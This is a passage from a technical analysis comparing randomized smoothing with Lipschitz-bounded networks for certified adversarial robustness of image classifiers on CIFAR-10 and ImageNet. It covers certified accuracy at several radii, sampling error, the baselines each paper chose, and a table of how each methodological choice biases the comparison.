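*LipNeXt* has no CIFAR-10 figure at this radius. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) includes a radius of 255/255 (1.0), but its overall comparison there consists of average ranks. The printed test statistics imply that the comparison covers six designs on 121 data sets. These ranks show how often one design beats another and do not give a percentage for CIFAR-10.

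The table therefore lists each Lipschitz network's certified accuracy at radius 108/255 as an upper limit on its certified accuracy at radius 1.0. AOL, a 2022 design, has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among the networks trained without generated images.

| Item | *LipNeXt*, 512 million parameters | AOL, 136 million (history) | rRCM-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified at ℓ2 radius 1.0 | Not stated; at most 55.8% | Not stated; at most 49.0% | 39.2% |
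| Input size | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 |
| Clean accuracy of the same model | 92.7% | 71.6% | Not in the results table; between 39.2% and 83.6% |
| σ, n and α | None | None | σ of 0.5 or 1.0; 100,000; 0.001 |
| Test images | Number not stated | Number not stated | 500 |
| Extra data | Images from a diffusion model | None | None mentioned |
| Cost of a label and radius | One run | One run | 100,000 runs, 16 seconds |

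The pixel scale, the abstention rule and the validity concerns are the same as for each paper's ImageNet entries. The AOL figures come second-hand from *LipNeXt*.

Dropping best-over-sigma entries does not affect the 39.2%, because the comparison fixed its radius in advance. The 83.6% becomes only an upper limit on this model's clean accuracy. The *LipNeXt* network's clean accuracy is at least nine points higher than the smoothed model's, so smoothing cannot be ahead on both clean and certified accuracy.

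Sampling error gives the smoothed figure an interval of ±4.3 points. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set would narrow this to about ±1 point, but at 16 seconds per image it would take about 44 hours on one card.

At radius 1.0, the Lipschitz networks' certified accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 55.8%, so this range doesn't settle whether they beat smoothing. Extrapolation suggests that smoothing leads. *LipNeXt* falls from 68.6% at 72/255 to 55.8% at 108/255. It would certify about 4% at 1.0 if it kept losing the same number of points for each 36/255 increase in radius, and about 24% if it kept losing the same proportion. For AOL, the two rules give about 19% and 28%. All four guesses are below smoothing's 39.2%, even after subtracting the sampling error from that figure.

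These guesses are less reliable than measurements, because neither rule has a theoretical basis and a network trained for radius 1.0 would do better there than one trained for smaller radii. To match the probabilistic result, though, a new version of *LipNeXt* would need 39% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, and the existing version already drops to 55.8% at 0.42.

The experimenters could calculate the missing figure for the existing network with almost no extra work by counting the correctly labelled images with a radius of at least 1.0.

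### Entries that would decide the CIFAR-10 comparison

Lin and colleagues list certified accuracies for smoothing on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 of 75.2% for their own method and 74.0% for an earlier one, UCAN. Both are above the 55.8% limit for *LipNeXt* and would settle the comparison in favor of smoothing if they were sound. The 75.2% figure is the Laplace-bridged estimate, which is not a certificate.

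UCAN needs a separate check. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) introduces this method, which smooths with different noise levels for different pixels. The paper runs certification on all CIFAR-10 test images and 500 random ImageNet images, with the usual sampling settings of n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

With uneven noise, the certified region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. Dividing each pixel value by its own σ gives Gaussian noise of equal variance in every pixel, so the ellipsoid is narrowest along the pixels with the least noise. The guaranteed ℓ2 radius is therefore the smallest σ times Φ⁻¹(p_A). The paper also reports a second measure, ALM, which reflects the volume of the region and so depends on the geometric mean of the noise levels.

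Suppose half of the pixel values get σ = 0.25, the other half get σ = 1.0, and p_A is 0.977, so Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2. The geometric mean of the σ values is 0.5, which gives a volume-based radius of 1.0. An attacker who changes only the pixels with σ = 0.25 can leave the certified region with an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5. In a table that mixed the two measures, smoothing's radius would appear twice as large as its ℓ2 radius.

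Lin and colleagues label their columns as ℓ2 radii and do not explain how they obtained the radii for UCAN. UCAN's 74.0% is 35 points above the rRCM result, with the same number of noisy copies. The gap is large enough that, before using the figure, a reader should confirm which radius it refers to and whether the noise levels depend on the test image. Without these two entries, the CIFAR-10 ranking at 1.0 remains undecided.

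The choice has no effect on ImageNet. At 1.0, Lin and colleagues list 50.1% for UCAN and 46.5% for their own method, and rRCM-B-Deep is higher than both.

An established method can have quite different figures in different papers. For smoothing with a diffusion denoiser on CIFAR-10, Lei and colleagues list certified accuracies of 69.9% at radius 0.25 and 37.4% at radius 1.0. The version with a pretrained classifier described in the previous section reached 74.4% and 29.9% at the same radii. Each is better at one radius, so a name such as "denoised smoothing" does not identify a single set of results. An experimenter who wants the strongest baseline has to choose it separately for each radius.

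### Radii where the grids do not meet

On ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, about 0.14, the largest *LipNeXt* network has 57.0% clean accuracy and certifies 41.2%. BRONet with generated images has 52.3% clean accuracy and certifies 40.7%. Lei and colleagues report nothing between 0 and 0.5, but their model that certifies 64.0% at 0.5 must certify at least that share at 36/255, which exceeds even the clean accuracy of the Lipschitz networks. The ranking holds with a sampling error of ±4.2 points. It would also hold if the Lipschitz network's images had a third of the side length, since 0.5 is about 3.5 times 36/255.

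The ranking is the same for the 2019 smoothed model with σ = 0.25. Its clean accuracy is 67%, ten points above the best Lipschitz network's, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 is at least 49%.

The CIFAR-10 results are less uniform. Each cell in the table shows the best published model, so different rows may come from different networks for both types of certifier. "Benchmark images only" means training without generated images.

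| ℓ2 radius | Smoothing, rRCM-B | Lipschitz, benchmark images only | Lipschitz, with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 83.6% | 85.0% | 92.7% |
| 36/255 (0.141) | 73.4% to 83.6% | 73.2% | 81.7% |
| 72/255 (0.282) | 61.4% to 73.4% | 59.2% | 68.6% |
| 108/255 (0.424) | 61.4% to 73.4% | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| 1.0 | 39.2% | At most 49.0% | At most 55.8% |

The lower limit for smoothing is higher than the results for networks trained only on benchmark images at all three radii in the Lipschitz grid. At 36/255 and 72/255 it leads by 0.2 and 2.2 points, which is less than the sampling error on 500 images. At 108/255 it leads by 12.4 points, so smoothing is ahead there. The clean accuracies are too close to rank.

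Neither smoothing nor the Lipschitz network trained with generated images leads at every radius. The Lipschitz network leads by nine points at radius 0, and the results at 36/255 and 72/255 are inconclusive. At 108/255, smoothing leads by at least 5.6 points. Subtracting one point for possible false certificates leaves 4.6 ± 4.4, so the lead is barely larger than its uncertainty. If these figures hold on the full test set, the two curves must cross between radius 0 and 108/255.

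The comparison is no clearer at radius 0.25, which is on the smoothing grid. rRCM-B certifies 73.4%, and the denoised pretrained classifier in the previous section reached 76.2% with the newer certification procedure. The certified accuracy of the best Lipschitz network with generated images must lie between 68.6% and 81.7%, so it could be higher or lower than both.

*LipNeXt* also isolates the contribution of the generated images by reporting results for its 256-million-parameter network with and without them. The images raise certified accuracy by 6.0 points at 36/255, 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. Comparing rRCM-B with the wrong one of these two networks would shift the gap by at least as much as the sampling error.

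### How each family's papers present the other

Neither *LipNeXt* nor Lei and colleagues include the other family in their results tables. *LipNeXt* reports results at radius 1.0, which smoothing papers usually use, but its ImageNet table compares it only with other Lipschitz networks. It claims an improvement of 8% at that radius, from 14.2% to 22.4%. The introduction presents smoothing as one of two main lines of research, but the detailed comparison is in an appendix, which calls smoothing "unsuitable for security-critical applications". The ImageNet table omits smoothed networks, which reached 37% certified accuracy at the same radius in 2019.

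The size of a gain also depends on the baseline when both certifiers belong to the same family. At 36/255, *LipNeXt* claims a gain of 3% over earlier work, which is about right for networks trained without generated images. In the same table, the gain over BRONet trained with generated images is 0.5 points, and the LipNeXt network has about 23 times as many parameters.

Brau and colleagues compare the families in a table of properties. Verification and Lipschitz-bounded networks get a tick for certification, while smoothing correctly gets a tick in brackets because it certifies "only in probabilistic terms". The table gives no accuracies, so readers can't use it to compare how many images each method certifies.

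Papers on smoothing tend to describe deterministic methods as hard to scale to large networks. Lei and colleagues write that researchers consider smoothing the "gold standard" among certified defences. Lei and colleagues also credit smoothing with useful certificates on ImageNet, and they cite four deterministic works, all from 2018 and 2019. Lin and colleagues say that deterministic approaches "often suffer from scalability issues" and cite six works from 2017 to 2019. Their main results table includes only smoothing methods.

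In their paper on dual smoothing, Sun and colleagues write that deterministic methods give exact guarantees but "scale poorly to large models". That was fair for bound propagation but needs qualifying for Lipschitz networks. Their citations run from 2018 to 2026 but include none of the Lipschitz designs that *LipNeXt* compares, and *LipNeXt* reported training networks with up to two billion parameters only a month after their paper. Lipschitz networks can therefore be made large, but the ImageNet results show that they still certify far fewer images than smoothed networks.

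Delattre and colleagues, whose radius formula combines smoothing with Lipschitz constants, say that for Lipschitz methods "establishing tight and practical guarantees remains challenging", especially when inputs have many values.

Zhang and colleagues give a more balanced account in their 2026 paper on detecting attacks. They treat smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for ℓ2 perturbations and say each has a "structural cost". Smoothing needs hundreds to thousands of runs for each prediction. Lipschitz networks lose clean accuracy and cannot use standard pretrained classifiers. The ImageNet figures support the criticism about clean accuracy, with 41.0% at radius 1.0. The criticism is weaker on CIFAR-10, where the Lipschitz network trained with generated images has higher clean accuracy than rRCM-B.

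The 2020 survey *SoK* puts probabilistic and deterministic certifiers in separate tables. This avoids treating a probabilistic certificate as an absolute one, but readers have to match the norm, radius, σ and test set themselves. A single table could keep the distinction by including a column for α, with "0" for deterministic methods, and putting approximate and exact certified accuracy in separate columns. The 2019 plot by Cohen and colleagues comes close to this by showing both kinds of certifier on the same axes.

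### The size of each choice

The sizes below come from the worked examples and published results in this and earlier sections. They would differ for other models and radii.

| Choice | Side it favours | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Converting ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 | Methods that certify ℓ∞ directly | Radius shrinks by a factor of 55 |
| Reading a standardised radius of 0.628 as a pixel radius | Deterministic | At least 19 points |
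| Comparing equal ℓ2 radii at different input sizes | The model with the larger input | Radius doubles when the side length doubles |
| Using 1,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000, at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.75 | Deterministic | 25 points |
| Testing only σ = 0.25 at radius 1.0, above its ceiling | Deterministic | 22 points |
| Leaving abstentions out of the denominator | Smoothing | 7 points in the invented 1,000-image example |
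| Leaving timeouts out of the denominator | Verifiers | 2 points for the MTL-IBP network |
| Counting rejections by a GloRo network as errors in clean accuracy | Smoothing | 30 points in the ten-image example |
| Giving the accuracy of an unsmoothed network as clean accuracy | Smoothing | Up to 26 points, part of it from different networks |
| Treating a best-over-sigma curve as one classifier | Smoothing | 17 points of clean accuracy at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10 |
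| Omitting the correction for false certificates | Smoothing | 1 point on 500 images, 0.2 on 10,000 |
| Testing on 500 images | Neither in particular | ±4.4 points for each figure near 50% |
| Copying a result for 400 ImageNet classes into a table for all 1,000 | Deterministic, in the *LipNeXt* case | 9 points |
| Using generated images on the Lipschitz side only | Deterministic | 6 to 12 points |
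| Using a pretrained classifier and denoiser on the smoothing side only | Smoothing | 8 to 15 points |
| Accepting Laplace-bridged radii as certificates | Smoothing | 75 points at radius 1.0 |
| Using a Lipschitz constant that is 1% too low | Deterministic | 0.5 points at 108/255 |
| Using the 2019 models to represent smoothing on ImageNet at radius 1.0 | Deterministic | 14 points |
| Using LiResNet to represent Lipschitz networks on ImageNet at radius 1.0 | Smoothing | 8 points |
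| Comparing accuracy without the cost of certification | Smoothing | About 100,000 network runs per image against one |
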